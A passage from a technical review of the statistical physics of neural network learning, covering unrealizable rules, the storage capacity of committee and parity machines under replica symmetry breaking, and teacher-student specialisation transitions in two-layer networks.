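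The reversed-wedge teacher labels an input by the sign of h, but reverses the label when h lies between −a and a. Martin and Mahoney use it as a simple model of a network with richer representations. They report jumps for a range of values of a when a binary student uses the same rule.

An ordinary perceptron cannot copy this teacher. *Dynamics of online Hebbian learning with structurally unrealizable restricted training sets* (Inoue and Coolen, 2001) uses this mismatch to study Hebbian learning. The best student usually does not have the teacher's weights. At a = 0.5, a student with the teacher's weights is wrong on 38% of inputs, but one at an angle of 25 degrees to them is wrong on 29%. The best angle grows as the wedge widens, then jumps to 180 degrees at a ≈ 0.8, because reversing every label then works better than any partial alignment. The lowest possible error peaks there, at about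 42%.

The high-temperature limit predicts how quickly each student approaches its lowest error:

| Teacher and student | Lowest possible error | Decay of the remaining error at high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels, continuous weights | p | T/α |
| Reversed labels, binary weights | p | jump at α/T = 1.69/(1−2p) |
| Noisy inputs, continuous weights | arccos(γ)/π | T/(2α) |
| Noisy inputs, binary weights | arccos(γ)/π | exponential |
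| Gaussian teacher, binary student | 20.6% | 1/α² |
| Threshold of 0.5, continuous student without one | 19% | slightly faster than 1/α |
| Reversed wedge with a = 0.5, ordinary continuous student | 29% | 1/α² |

### When a better fit hurts

With noisy labels, the student with the fewest training errors is often not the one that generalizes best. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the teacher itself fails on about 10% of the training examples. At a load of 3, a perceptron with continuous weights can fit all but about 3% of completely random labels. It can fit the noisy labels at least as well, but only by adjusting its weights to the noise.

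A positive temperature helps because it allows students to make errors. If each label is wrong with probability p, the probability that a student with E training errors is the teacher is proportional to [p/(1−p)]^E. This equals the Boltzmann factor e^(−E/T) when

T = 1/ln[(1−p)/p].

For p = 0.1, this temperature is 0.46. A random student drawn at this temperature is statistically equivalent to the teacher and makes about as many training errors. The majority vote of such students is Bayes-optimal, so no other temperature gives a vote with a lower average error.

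*Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) had already used the replica method to study how thermal noise improves learning from noisy examples. Seung and colleagues found more generally that the generalisation error for an unlearnable rule need not increase with temperature. Martin and Mahoney suggest, as a qualitative analogy, that stopping the training of a deep network early has a similar effect to raising the temperature. They do not calculate the temperature of any real network.

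The same fitting of chance variation explains why the annealed and high-temperature approximations fail for unlearnable rules. When a rule is learnable, students close to the teacher make few training errors, so their error counts vary little by chance. With an unlearnable rule, even the best student gets many examples wrong, and some worse students make fewer training errors by chance. Training at a low temperature selects these worse students. Both approximations miss this selection because they average over training sets first.

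In Sporre's binary perceptron with noisy inputs, the error at high temperature approaches its lowest possible value exponentially. Replica symmetry at a fixed temperature gives a much slower decay, as ln α/α, but the entropy of that solution eventually becomes negative. One-step replica symmetry breaking gives a decay of (ln α/α)², which is still far slower than exponential. Seung and colleagues also found that unlearnable rules can produce true spin-glass phases, in which high barriers separate many almost equally good students.

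## Storage capacity of two-layer networks

A network with a hidden layer can produce the same output in several ways, which increases the number of random labels it can fit. In a tree committee, each of the K hidden units has N/K weights, and the load α is still the number of examples per weight. Because N goes to infinity before K does, the hidden layer is much smaller than the input even when K is large.

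### Where the overlaps enter

Two replicas of a tree committee have K overlaps, one for each hidden unit. Overlaps between different hidden units do not enter the calculation, because the units receive independent inputs. The entropy term in the exponent of ⟨Vⁿ⟩ is now the average of ½ ln det Q_k over the hidden units, where Q_k is the overlap matrix of unit k, since each unit's weight vector lies on its own sphere. The energy term is still α times the logarithm of the probability that all n replicas fit one random example, but this probability depends on all K overlap matrices.

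The hidden units are interchangeable, so the calculation takes all K matrices to be equal. With replica symmetry a single overlap q remains, and at zero margin the quenched average is the minimum of

g(q) = ½[q/(1−q) + ln(1−q)] + α ∫Dt₁…Dt_K ln Σ_τ Π_k H(τ_k √q t_k/√(1−q)).

The sum runs over every string τ of hidden signs whose majority is +1. Examples labelled −1 contribute the same amount, by symmetry. For K = 1 the sum has one term and the formula is Gardner's. For larger K the sum has 2^(K−1) terms, one for each internal representation that gives the label +1, and the integral has K dimensions.

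### Three hidden units

As q approaches 1, the largest term dominates the sum. *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* (Malzahn and Engel, 1999) interprets this limit in terms of each hidden unit's weighted input, or field. Before learning, each field is a standard Gaussian variable. If the signs of the fields already give the correct output, learning leaves the fields unchanged. Otherwise, it reverses the signs that need the least adjustment by moving the corresponding fields just across zero.

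The replica-symmetric capacity is 1 divided by the average squared distance that a field must move to correct an example, where examples that need no correction count as zero. For a single perceptron, half of the examples need a correction, and their average squared distance is 1. The average over all examples is therefore 1/2, which gives a capacity of 2.

In a committee with K = 3, before learning, exactly two hidden units vote wrongly on three eighths of the examples. Reversing the weaker of the two votes requires a squared change in that unit's field of 0.363 on average. All three units are wrong on another eighth of the examples, and reversing the two weakest votes requires squared changes that total 0.897 on average. The average over all examples is 0.248, so the capacity is 4.02. After learning, all three units vote correctly on only one eighth of the examples, and the vote on the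 rest is 2 to 1.

In a parity machine, reversing any one sign corrects a wrong output, so learning can always reverse the sign of the smallest of the three fields. The average cost is then only 0.096, and the capacity is 10.4. Malzahn and Engel also considered an AND machine, whose output is +1 only if all three hidden signs are +1. Its capacity is 1.31, less than a perceptron's, because an example labelled +1 has only one possible internal representation.

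One-step replica symmetry breaking lowers the committee's capacity to 3.14, slightly above the value from earlier calculations, and the parity machine's to about 5. It leaves the AND machine's capacity unchanged. At 3.14, the committee stores 9.4 examples for every weight in a single hidden perceptron, whereas that perceptron could store only 2 per weight if its output on every example were prescribed.

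*Broken symmetries in multilayered perceptrons* (Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes the geometry behind the correction. Beyond a critical load, the solutions of a tree committee split into many disjoint regions with nearly equal entropies. Simulations in the paper with three hidden units confirmed that the split happens far below capacity. The critical load stays finite as the number of hidden units, K, grows.

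### The central limit theorem

For large K the K-dimensional integral simplifies. The vote total divided by √K is a sum of K independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the totals of the n replicas become jointly Gaussian. If two replicas have overlap q, a hidden unit has the same sign in both with probability 1 − arccos(q)/π. The covariance of the two vote totals is therefore

q_e = (2/π) arcsin q.

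The committee's output is correct when its vote total has the right sign, just as a perceptron's is when its weighted sum does. Gardner's formula therefore still applies, with q_e replacing q only in the energy term.

This substitution has a large effect near q = 1, where arcsin has an infinite slope. Two solutions whose weights overlap by 0.99 have vote totals that overlap by only 0.91. In general 1 − q_e is about (2/π)√(2(1−q)), and for q close to 1

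g(q) ≈ 1/[2(1−q)] − πα/[8√(2(1−q))].

For a perceptron, both terms diverge at the same rate, and the capacity is the load at which they cancel. Here the first term diverges faster, so g has a minimum below q = 1 at any load. For large α, the minimum is at 1 − q = 128/(π²α²), and the logarithm of the typical volume is about −π²α²/256 per weight. A tree committee with infinitely many hidden units therefore has no finite capacity.

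The replica-symmetric capacity grows as √K, where K is the number of hidden units. On half of the examples the vote goes the wrong way, typically by a number of votes of order √K, so about √K hidden units have to change sign. Roughly √K of the units have fields within 1/√K of zero. Reversing one of these fields takes a squared change of about 1/K, so reversing all of them takes a total of about 1/√K. The capacity is inversely proportional to this total and therefore grows as √K. A more careful sum gives about 4.8√K.

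### The Mitchison–Durbin bound

The capacity of a tree committee cannot grow as √K, because Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin had proved in 1989 that it grows no faster than ln K. Barkai and colleagues pointed out the contradiction, as did Andreas Engel and co-workers, who had also found √K growth.

Schläfli's count shows why a logarithmic bound must exist. Write the hidden units' signs on all P examples as a table, with one row per example and one column per hidden unit. A hidden unit with N/K weights can label αN inputs in about (eαK)^(N/K) ways, so the K units together can produce about (eαK)^N different tables. Each table determines all the outputs. The network therefore cannot produce more labellings than tables, and to fit most of the 2^(αN) possible labellings it needs

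α ln 2 ≤ ln(eαK).

For large K, this limits the capacity to ln K/ln 2 to leading order. At K = 100 the limit is about 11.6, whereas 4.8√K gives 48. For K = 3, counting without the large-K approximation gives a limit of 5.42. The committee machine's replica-symmetric capacity of 4.02 is below this limit, but the parity machine's 10.4 is nearly twice as large. The parity machine's one-step value of about 5 is below the limit.

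The one-step solution also resolves the contradiction for the committee. Barkai and colleagues found that the capacity still diverges with K, "probably logarithmically". Urbanczik estimated it more precisely by finding when the Gaussian approximation fails. The approximation requires that many more than √K hidden units change sign between solutions in the same cluster, because correcting a typical wrong vote takes about √K changes. With replica symmetry, this condition holds for loads well below √K. With one-step symmetry breaking, solutions within a cluster become much more alike as the load rises, with 1 − q₁ falling exponentially with α². The approximation then holds only for loads well below √(ln K), so the capacity must be at least of that order.

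### Counting internal representations

Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, derived the growth law by directly counting the tables of hidden signs. Each table T that gives the correct outputs occupies a region of weight space with volume V_T, and these volumes add up to the Gardner volume. Fixing the table prescribes the labels for every hidden unit, so the weights in each region are the solutions to K ordinary perceptron problems, each with a convex solution set. The full solution space is complicated only because it contains so many regions.

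Monasson and Zecchina counted these regions by calculating the typical logarithm of Σ_T V_T^r, where V_T is the volume of the region with table T. At r = 1 the sum is the Gardner volume, and the derivative of the logarithm with respect to r gives the number of regions that make up most of this volume. As r approaches 0, every region with a positive volume contributes 1, so the sum is the number of tables that the network can realise. The calculation requires continuing both r and the usual number of replicas, n, from whole numbers. It also uses two overlaps, one between solutions with the same table and one between solutions with different tables.

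For large K, both counts have the same leading behaviour. The logarithm of the number of regions, divided by N, is

ln K − π²α²/256.

The two terms have a simple origin. The hidden units can produce about (eαK)^N tables in total, which accounts for ln K. The share of weight space that gives the correct outputs is e^(−Nπ²α²/256), and the share of suitable tables is about the same. No suitable tables remain when the two terms cancel, which happens at

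α_c = (16/π)√(ln K) ≈ 5.1√(ln K).

Urbanczik showed that this count and one-step replica symmetry breaking lead to practically the same equations. Replicas in the same group correspond to solutions with the same table, and the parameter m corresponds to r. In the one-step calculation, m goes to zero at capacity, which is the limit used to count tables.

The agreement is not a proof, because the load at which the number of tables stops being exponential should be a lower bound on capacity, and a few regions might survive beyond it. For K = 1, each training set has only one suitable table, so this lower bound is zero although the capacity is 2. Urbanczik's simplified one-step calculation gives an upper bound, yet for finite K the two bounds coincide. He concluded that replica symmetry must fail among solutions with different tables, but that the error probably vanishes for large K. Monasson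 and Zecchina's stability test supports this, because their solution is unstable by an amount that shrinks as 1/K.

The formula predicts how the capacity grows with K much better than it predicts the capacity itself. At K = 3 it gives 5.3 instead of 3.14. The term π²α²/256 also cannot be accurate at loads below 18, because it would make the typical volume larger than the average volume of 2^(−P). The predicted capacity reaches 18 only when K is about 250,000, so the neglected corrections are important for any ordinary hidden layer.

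### The parity machine

In a parity machine, the smallest correction changes only the smallest of the K fields, which is typically of order 1/K. The squared size of this correction is of order 1/K², so the replica-symmetric capacity grows as K². *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network* (1990) reports this result and finds that one-step replica symmetry breaking lowers the capacity to ln K/ln 2. The paper notes that this value coincides with the theoretical upper bound and suggests that it is exact.

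| Tree machine | K = 3, replica symmetry | K = 3, one-step RSB | Large K, replica symmetry | Large K, with RSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 4.02 | 3.14 | 4.8√K | 5.1√(ln K) |
| Parity | 10.4 | about 5 | 0.64K² | ln K/ln 2 |

The parity machine can reach the bound because its possible solutions behave almost independently. Reversing any one hidden sign reverses the output, so two weight settings that differ in many hidden signs give practically unrelated outputs. A table of hidden signs therefore fits random labels with probability 2^(−αN), nearly independently of the other tables, and suitable tables run out when their expected number falls below one. Consistent with this, solutions from different clusters have zero overlap in Malzahn and Engel's one-step solution for K = 3. In a committee, reversing a few hidden signs usually leaves the output unchanged, so many tables succeed or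 fail together and a typical training set has fewer suitable tables than average.

The same difference appears with binary weights, where no network can store more than one random label per weight. A binary perceptron stores 0.83 labels per weight. Barkai and colleagues calculated 0.92 for a tree committee with three hidden units and 0.95 for one with many, and an exhaustive search of small networks closely matched the three-unit result. They saw no sign of replica symmetry breaking below capacity. A parity machine can reach the limit of one. *Information theory of a multilayer neural network with discrete weights* (1992) extends this result to weights with 2l possible values, for which the capacity is log₂(2l), or one label per bit of weight. The number of possible values for which this holds grows with the logarithm of K.

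### Fully connected committees

In a fully connected committee, the hidden units share their inputs, so the overlaps between different hidden units matter too. Urbanczik found that at capacity these overlaps are negative, about −1/K for each pair. Each overlap is small, but together they make the K weight vectors add up to zero.

A committee with orthogonal weight vectors wastes capacity because it acts too much like a single perceptron, which can store only 2N random labels. The perceptron whose weights are the sum of the hidden units' weights gives the same output as the committee on about 80% of inputs, even when K is large. When the hidden units' weight vectors sum to zero, no perceptron predicts the committee's output better than chance.

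The resulting capacity is

α_c = [16/(π−2)]√(ln K) ≈ 14√(ln K),

about 2.75 times that of the tree. If the hidden units had to stay orthogonal, the two capacities would be equal. Urbanczik's derivation replaces the largest term of a sum over internal representations by the whole sum, so it gives an upper bound within the one-step theory, and he argued without a full proof that the bound is tight to leading order. Xiong, Kwon and Oh had obtained the same √(ln K) growth in 1997.

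Fully connected networks also have a permutation symmetry, because exchanging two hidden units of a committee does not change its output. Barkai and colleagues found that at low loads, a continuous path of solutions connects a network with its permuted copies. At higher loads, the symmetry breaks and the copies lie in separate regions. These regions have exactly equal volumes because they differ only in the order of the hidden units, unlike the regions of the tree, whose volumes are nearly equal.

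### Smooth and rectified activations

The capacity of a sign committee diverges because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip the sign of a hidden unit's output. Modern networks instead use continuous activation functions φ, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The tree network's output is then the sign of K^(−1/2) Σ_k c_k φ(h_k), where h_k is the field of hidden unit k and the output weights c_k are fixed at +1 or −1.

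The central limit theorem applies as before. In the energy term, the covariance Δ(q) of φ between two replicas replaces q. Annesi and colleagues point out that Δ also appears in the theory of infinitely wide networks with random weights, where its argument is the overlap between two inputs instead of between two weight vectors.

For the sign function, Δ(q) has an infinite slope at q = 1. For an activation whose derivative φ′ has a finite mean square, the slope there is ⟨φ′²⟩, where the brackets denote an average over a standard Gaussian field. The entropy and energy terms then diverge at the same rate again, and they cancel at the replica-symmetric capacity

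α_c = 2⟨φ′²⟩/Var(φ).

This capacity stays finite as K grows. For a linear activation both averages are 1 and the capacity is 2, so a linear hidden layer gives no improvement over the perceptron. ReLU has a slope of 1 on half of its inputs, so ⟨φ′²⟩ = ½. Its output variance is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34, which gives a capacity of 2.93. The error function erf(λx) approaches the sign function as λ grows, and the formula diverges as 4λ/π.

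Replica symmetry also fails for these networks. Annesi and colleagues calculated the capacity with full RSB by extrapolating the pressure, as they did for the perceptron with a negative margin. Swish, in the last row, is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

| Activation | Replica symmetry fails at | Capacity, replica symmetry | One-step RSB | Full RSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
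| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

The first step of symmetry breaking accounts for almost all of the correction. For ReLU, it lowers the capacity by 9%, and all further steps together lower it by another 0.5%. For the other three activations, the further steps change the capacity by less than 0.1%. Stojnic's later work on rigorous upper bounds for tree committees gives values that match those from the lower levels of this scheme.

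A wide ReLU tree stores about a third more labels per weight than a perceptron, and a tanh tree about 15% more. The number of labels per weight stays bounded as the hidden layer widens, but the total number stored still grows with the number of weights.

### Fully connected networks with smooth activations

*Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) makes the corresponding calculation for fully connected networks with many hidden units. The capacity per weight again stays finite. When the weight vector of each of the K hidden units is multiplied by that unit's output weight, the resulting vectors have pairwise overlaps of −1/(K−1), the lowest value that K equally correlated vectors can have. In this calculation, the overlaps have this value at every load, not just at capacity.

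The effect is easiest to see by splitting the activation into a constant, a linear part with slope ⟨φ′⟩ and a nonlinear remainder. The linear parts of all the hidden units add up to what a single perceptron would compute from the summed weights. Since these weights cancel, only the nonlinear remainder is left to fit the labels. The replica-symmetric capacity becomes

α_c = 2(⟨φ′²⟩ − ⟨φ′⟩²)/(Var(φ) − ⟨φ′⟩²).

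| Activation | Tree, replica symmetry | Fully connected, replica symmetry | Fully connected, one-step RSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 7.223 | 4.186 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 4 | 3.375 |

The quadratic activation x² has no linear part, so full connection does not raise its replica-symmetric capacity. For erf, which is nearly linear for small inputs, removing the linear part almost triples this capacity. One-step RSB then lowers the value for erf by 42%, which removes much of the gain. Because this correction is so large, further steps of RSB might matter more than they do in the tree, but Nishiyama and Ohzeki did not calculate them. In their experiments, gradient descent stopped finding solutions at loads below the one-step values, which is compatible with the theory but does not test how accurate these values are.

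They also calculated the load at which permutation symmetry breaks. Below this transition, two typical solutions have no preferred matching between their hidden units. The matching appears gradually from a load of 0.897 for ReLU and 0.785 for the quadratic activation. For erf, a second type of solution with clearly matched hidden units appears at 3.95 and abruptly becomes dominant at 4.14, just below the one-step capacity of 4.19. In all three cases, replica symmetry breaks at the same transition. The symmetric state eventually becomes unstable if the average second derivative ⟨φ″⟩ is nonzero, as for ReLU, but remains stable if it is zero, as for odd functions such as erf. The transition can still be abrupt when the average is nonzero. With 0.05x² added to erf, the symmetric state becomes unstable at 7.09, but an abrupt transition occurs earlier, at 3.57.

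### Two-layer linear networks that store facts

In a different storage problem, a network must recall one answer out of many. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied p pairs of random d-dimensional vectors, which could represent cities and their countries. A matrix W maps each input to an output vector. The network recalls a pair correctly if this vector has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any of the other p − 1 answers.

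A random W recalls a given pair with probability 1/p. If the pairs were independent, the average volume would be p^(−p) = e^(−p ln p). W has d² weights, so the natural measure of load is p ln p/d². Storing p pairs takes p log₂ p bits, so one unit of this load corresponds to 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits per weight. At the capacity of ½, the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per weight, compared with 2 for a perceptron with random labels.

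All the pairs share the same set of answers, so their constraints are not independent and Gardner's method does not apply directly. Giorlandino and colleagues replaced the problem with a decoupled one, in which every input has its own set of p random answers. The decoupled problem's replica-symmetric capacity is ½. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved the same value for the original problem.

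A two-layer linear network with m hidden units computes W = QRᵀ, where Q and R each have d rows and m columns, so it can only represent matrices of rank m or less. Unlike in the committee calculations, m is proportional to d. In a random d × d matrix, the m largest singular values contribute some share of the sum of all squared singular values, and the predicted capacity is half that share.

With m = d/4 this gives 0.31, and with m = d/2 it gives 0.45 (Giorlandino and colleagues quote 0.46). Halving the hidden layer from d to d/2 reduces the capacity by only about a tenth. A matrix of rank m has only 2md − m² free parameters, so the narrower networks store more per free parameter, with 0.71 at m = d/4 and 0.60 at m = d/2, compared with 0.50 at full rank.

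Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the predicted capacity is exact for the decoupled problem, even though the set of low-rank matrices is not convex and replica symmetry could easily have failed, as it does for committees. They also proved that the original problem has solutions up to the same load, but they did not rule out solutions at higher loads.

The best matrices reach a higher load than Hebb's rule, which reaches only about 1/8. To beat p − 1 random competitors, the correct answer needs a score of about √(2 ln p), in units of the competitors' standard deviation. Under Hebb's rule, the scores of correct answers vary widely, so their average must be much higher than this threshold for the lowest scores to exceed it. The optimal matrix raises nearly all of these scores to just above the threshold. In simulations with finite d, trained networks stored more pairs than the formula predicts,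 because the corrections to it shrink only as 1/ln p.

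## Learning curves of two-layer networks with few hidden units

When a student committee machine learns from a teacher committee machine, it sees the teacher's majority vote but not the votes of the teacher's hidden units. Below, both machines have K hidden units unless stated otherwise, and K is much smaller than the input dimension N. The load α is still the number of examples per weight, which is P/(KN) for a fully connected network and P/N for a tree.

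### Overlaps between hidden units

Describing a fully connected committee requires three matrices of overlaps between weight vectors. The first is R_kl = w_k·B_l/N, where w_k is the weight vector of student unit k and B_l is that of teacher unit l. The second contains the overlaps between units of the same student, and the third contains those between units of two different students. The teacher's weight vectors are random and therefore nearly orthogonal.

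Because of the hidden units' permutation symmetry, every student that fits the data has K! − 1 reordered copies that fit equally well. If typical students include all these copies in equal measure, each student unit has the same average overlap with every teacher unit. Schwarze and Hertz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, allowed for this symmetric solution and for a specialised one, in which each student unit resembles one particular teacher unit more than the others. With a suitable numbering of the units, the overlaps are

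R_kk = q + r/K, and R_kl = r/K for k ≠ l.

The overlap q measures specialisation and is zero in the symmetric solution. Each of the other overlaps is small, but together they affect the output as much as q does because there are so many of them.

### Why the error levels off

As in the storage problem, the linear parts of the hidden units' outputs add up to what a single perceptron with the summed weights would compute. For sign units, this linear part accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of the teacher's vote total, and the nonlinear part accounts for the rest.

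If the number of examples is proportional to N instead of KN, the examples are enough to learn the N components of the summed weight vector but not the KN individual weights. Each student unit therefore has the same small overlap with every teacher unit. Gabrié and colleagues note that committee machines with so little data do no better than linear models such as perceptrons.

As P/N grows, the student learns the summed vector almost perfectly, but its error levels off. The student's and teacher's vote totals have the same linear part but unrelated remainders, so the correlation between the totals is 2/π. For a student that fits all the examples, this gives an error of arccos(2/π)/π, or 28%.

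The perceptron with the summed weights would have an error of only 20.6%, because it has no random remainder of its own, but it could not fit all the training examples. A student at a positive temperature does not have to fit them all, so its hidden units can become more alike, which brings its output closer to the perceptron's. Schwarze and Hertz therefore found, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, that the error on the plateau falls as the temperature rises. Their earlier annealed calculation had given 20.6% at every temperature.

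*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) also reports a plateau of 28%, under the name "Bayes-optimal error". This error is defined there as half the mean squared difference between the true label and its posterior average, which equals the probability that a Gibbs student is wrong. A majority vote over the version space is wrong on only 20.6% of inputs, because averaging removes the random differences between students.

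### The specialisation transition

To do better, the student's units have to specialise. When K is large and the student fits all the examples, q is the only unknown left in the replica calculation. Each matched pair of units contributes arcsin q to the correlation between the vote totals, and the many small overlaps contribute r. The student has already learned the summed weight vector, which means that q + r = 1. The correlation is therefore

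ρ = (2/π)(1 − q + arcsin q), and ε = arccos(ρ)/π.

The logarithm of the typical volume, per weight, is the largest value of

g(q) = ½[q + ln(1−q)] + 2α ∫Dt H(u) ln H(u), with u = √ρ t/√(1−ρ).

This is the function for Gibbs learning in a perceptron, with ρ replacing q in the energy term.

For small q, specialisation lowers the entropy by about q²/4. Its benefit is much smaller, because arcsin q − q is about q³/6. Slight specialisation therefore lowers g at every load, so the symmetric solution q = 0 is a local maximum.

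Aubin and colleagues found that a second maximum, with strong specialisation, appears at α = 7.17 and becomes the higher one at 7.65. At that point q jumps from zero to about 0.93, and the error drops from 28% to about 20%. With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the jump requires 7.65 million examples, although about 100,000 are enough to learn most of the summed weight vector.

After the jump, the error approaches 1.25/α, twice the value for a perceptron at the same load. If each student unit is at a small angle θ to its teacher unit, the committee's error is proportional to √θ, whereas a perceptron's is proportional to θ. Halving the committee's error therefore requires reducing every angle to a quarter of its value, which lowers the entropy per weight by twice as much as halving a perceptron's error does.

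The annealed approximation also predicts a plateau, a jump and then a 1/α decay, but it places the jump at a load of about 19.8 at zero temperature. In both calculations the symmetric state remains metastable however many examples there are, as Hertz and Schwarze (1993) also stress in *Generalization in large committee machines*. Training algorithms can therefore get stuck on the plateau even with far more examples than specialisation requires.

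With binary weights, the plateau is the same, but the error then jumps directly to zero. On the plateau, the student can partly predict each new label, so the label supplies only 0.62 bits of information on average. Each weight contains one bit, so no wrong students remain beyond a load of 1/0.62, or about 1.62. Schwarze and Hertz found that the replica-symmetric entropy of the symmetric state becomes negative at larger loads, so a correct description of this metastable state requires replica symmetry breaking.

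### Tree committees

In a tree committee, each hidden unit has its own inputs, so exchanging two units' weights changes the output. Each student unit can be compared only with the teacher unit that receives the same inputs. For many hidden units, the correlation between the vote totals is (2/π) arcsin q, which is proportional to q when q is small. The benefit of a small q now outweighs the penalty, so the student begins to learn each teacher unit from the first examples.

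Schwarze and Hertz found no transition at any load or temperature when the weights are continuous. The error again approaches 1.25/α, so full connection delays learning but does not change the final decay. At a load of 7, the tree's error is about 18%, while the fully connected committee is still at its plateau of 28%.

Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, found that the error decays as 1.25/α when α is large but much smaller than K. They conjectured that it falls to 0.62/α, the perceptron's value, once α is of order K, a change that the limit of many hidden units does not show. For a fixed K and a very large load, a mistake by one hidden unit changes the output only if the other votes are tied, and a label gives information about that unit only in the same case. The probability of a tie therefore cancels, and the error follows the same law as for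 a perceptron.

With binary weights, the tree's error jumps to zero at every temperature. At T = 1 and with many hidden units, the jump occurs at α = 1.98, and the poor state remains metastable up to α = 3.56. The binary perceptron behaves similarly, though its poor state has a lower error than the tree's. Mato and Parga's annealed calculations for intermediate numbers of hidden units suggested that the learning curve changes smoothly between these two cases.

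### Parity machines

In a parity machine, partial knowledge of the hidden units is worth much less, because a single wrong sign reverses the output. If each student unit in a tree parity machine has overlap q with its teacher unit, the correlation between the two outputs is

[(2/π) arcsin q]^K.

For a small overlap q, the benefit of learning is proportional to q^K, while the entropy loss is still q²/4. With two hidden units, both are proportional to q², and the benefit exceeds the loss only when the load α is above π²/8 ≈ 1.23. The student's error is 50% below this load and falls continuously above it. With three or more hidden units, the loss always exceeds the benefit when q is small, so the student has to jump to a large overlap.

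Hansel, Mato and Meunier studied the machine with two hidden units in 1992, and Manfred Opper calculated learning curves for up to four. Kinzel emphasises how strange it is that, below the threshold, the student fits a number of examples proportional to N without error yet predicts new labels no better than chance.

For large K, the threshold is ln K/ln 2, the same as the storage capacity. Monasson and Zecchina explain this by counting tables of hidden-unit signs. Below the threshold, exponentially many tables fit the teacher's labels, and a typical student has a different table from the teacher's and zero overlap with the teacher. At the threshold, only the teacher's table remains.

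Once the student has the right table, each hidden unit is a perceptron with N/K weights and known labels. Its load is αK and its error is about 0.62/(αK), so the K small errors add up to about 0.62/α for any K. With 1,024 hidden units, for example, the threshold is at α = 10, where the error drops from 50% to about 6%.

A tree committee's learning curve shows no such feature at its storage capacity. A committee student can partly predict the teacher's labels from the beginning, whereas for a parity student below the threshold they are indistinguishable from random ones. The number of random labels a committee can store therefore has little bearing on how well it learns a rule.

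### Exact curves for two hidden units

For a general K, Aubin and colleagues write the replica solution in terms of one K × K overlap matrix q. A single matrix is enough because student–teacher and student–student overlaps are equal, as in Gibbs learning for a perceptron. The solution is the extremum of

ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − ½ Tr(rq),

where α here means P/N. The matrix r describes how much the examples reveal about the K weights attached to one input. The function ψ comes from the problem of estimating those K weights from noisy observations, and Ψ from predicting one label when the hidden units' fields are only partly known. Aubin and colleagues proved the formula under a technical assumption. Its K-dimensional integrals make it hard to evaluate for more than a few hidden units.

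One solved case is the fully connected committee with two hidden units (K = 2), whose output is 0 when the units disagree. With Gaussian weights, specialisation begins continuously at 2.04 examples per input, or 1.02 per weight. Below that load, the best estimates of the two teacher vectors are identical.

With binary weights, the optimal error jumps to zero at 1.54 examples per input. This equals 0.77 examples per weight, which is consistent with the information limit because each three-valued label supplies up to 1.5 bits here. A message-passing algorithm specialises at 1.58 examples per input and reaches zero error only at 1.99.

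The table gives transition loads per weight, at zero temperature except where noted.

| Network | Continuous weights | Binary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tree committee, many hidden units | No transition | Jump to zero error, at 1.98 for T = 1 |
| Fully connected committee, K = 2 | Gradual specialisation from 1.02 | Jump to zero error at 0.77 |
| Fully connected committee, many hidden units | Jump at 7.65 | Jump to zero error at 1.62 |
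| Parity machine, K = 2 | Gradual learning from 1.23 | Jump to zero error at 1 |
| Tree parity machine, many hidden units | Jump at ln K/ln 2 | Jump to zero error at 1 |

The binary parity machines jump at a load of 1, the information limit, because their labels are unpredictable until then.

### Networks with continuous outputs

In a soft committee, the hidden units have a smooth or piecewise linear activation and the output is their sum. The error is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* studies S-shaped activations at high temperature. Specialisation sets in continuously with two hidden units and abruptly with three or more. With many hidden units, it requires a number of examples proportional to KN times the temperature.

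At low temperature, real-valued labels are far more informative than labels that give only a sign. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* uses the replica method and finds that, as the temperature goes to zero, the error drops to zero at α = 1, where there are as many equations as unknown weights.

The shape of the activation also affects how specialisation begins. For an S-shaped activation, which is an odd function, the benefit of specialisation begins at order q³, as it does for sign units. ReLU has an even part, |h|/2, which adds a benefit of order q². This can outweigh the entropy cost even when q is small, so specialisation can begin gradually. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds such a transition, with an error that falls linearly just beyond it.

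Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, show that the type of transition can depend on temperature. Their quenched calculation agrees with a continuous transition for ReLU at moderate temperatures but gives a discontinuous one at low temperatures. The difference comes from a third kind of solution, which they call memorisation, in which different students trained on the same examples develop similar hidden units that do not match the teacher's.

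At zero temperature, if the penalty on large weights is weak, a network with too few examples to specialise memorises them instead of settling into the symmetric state. The symmetric state generalises better here, so a stronger penalty helps. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that the best penalty strength changes abruptly as the training set grows, unlike in convex problems.

### Students and teachers of different sizes

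A student can also have more hidden units than its teacher. Schwarze, Opper and Kinzel studied a committee of three binary perceptrons that learns from a single binary perceptron at high temperature. According to Kinzel, all three units have the same overlap with the teacher at first, and the error falls smoothly. Then one unit suddenly matches the teacher exactly, and at a higher load a second one does too. These two units form a majority, so the third unit's weights no longer affect the output. Its overlap with the teacher falls to zero because most weight vectors have almost no overlap with the teacher.

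Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* deals with a student that is too small. Student and teacher are binary tree committees. The student has a fraction γ² of the teacher's hidden units, and each of its units receives a fraction δ² of the corresponding teacher unit's inputs. The missing parts act as noise, and for many hidden units the error is

ε = arccos[γ (2/π) arcsin(δR)]/π,

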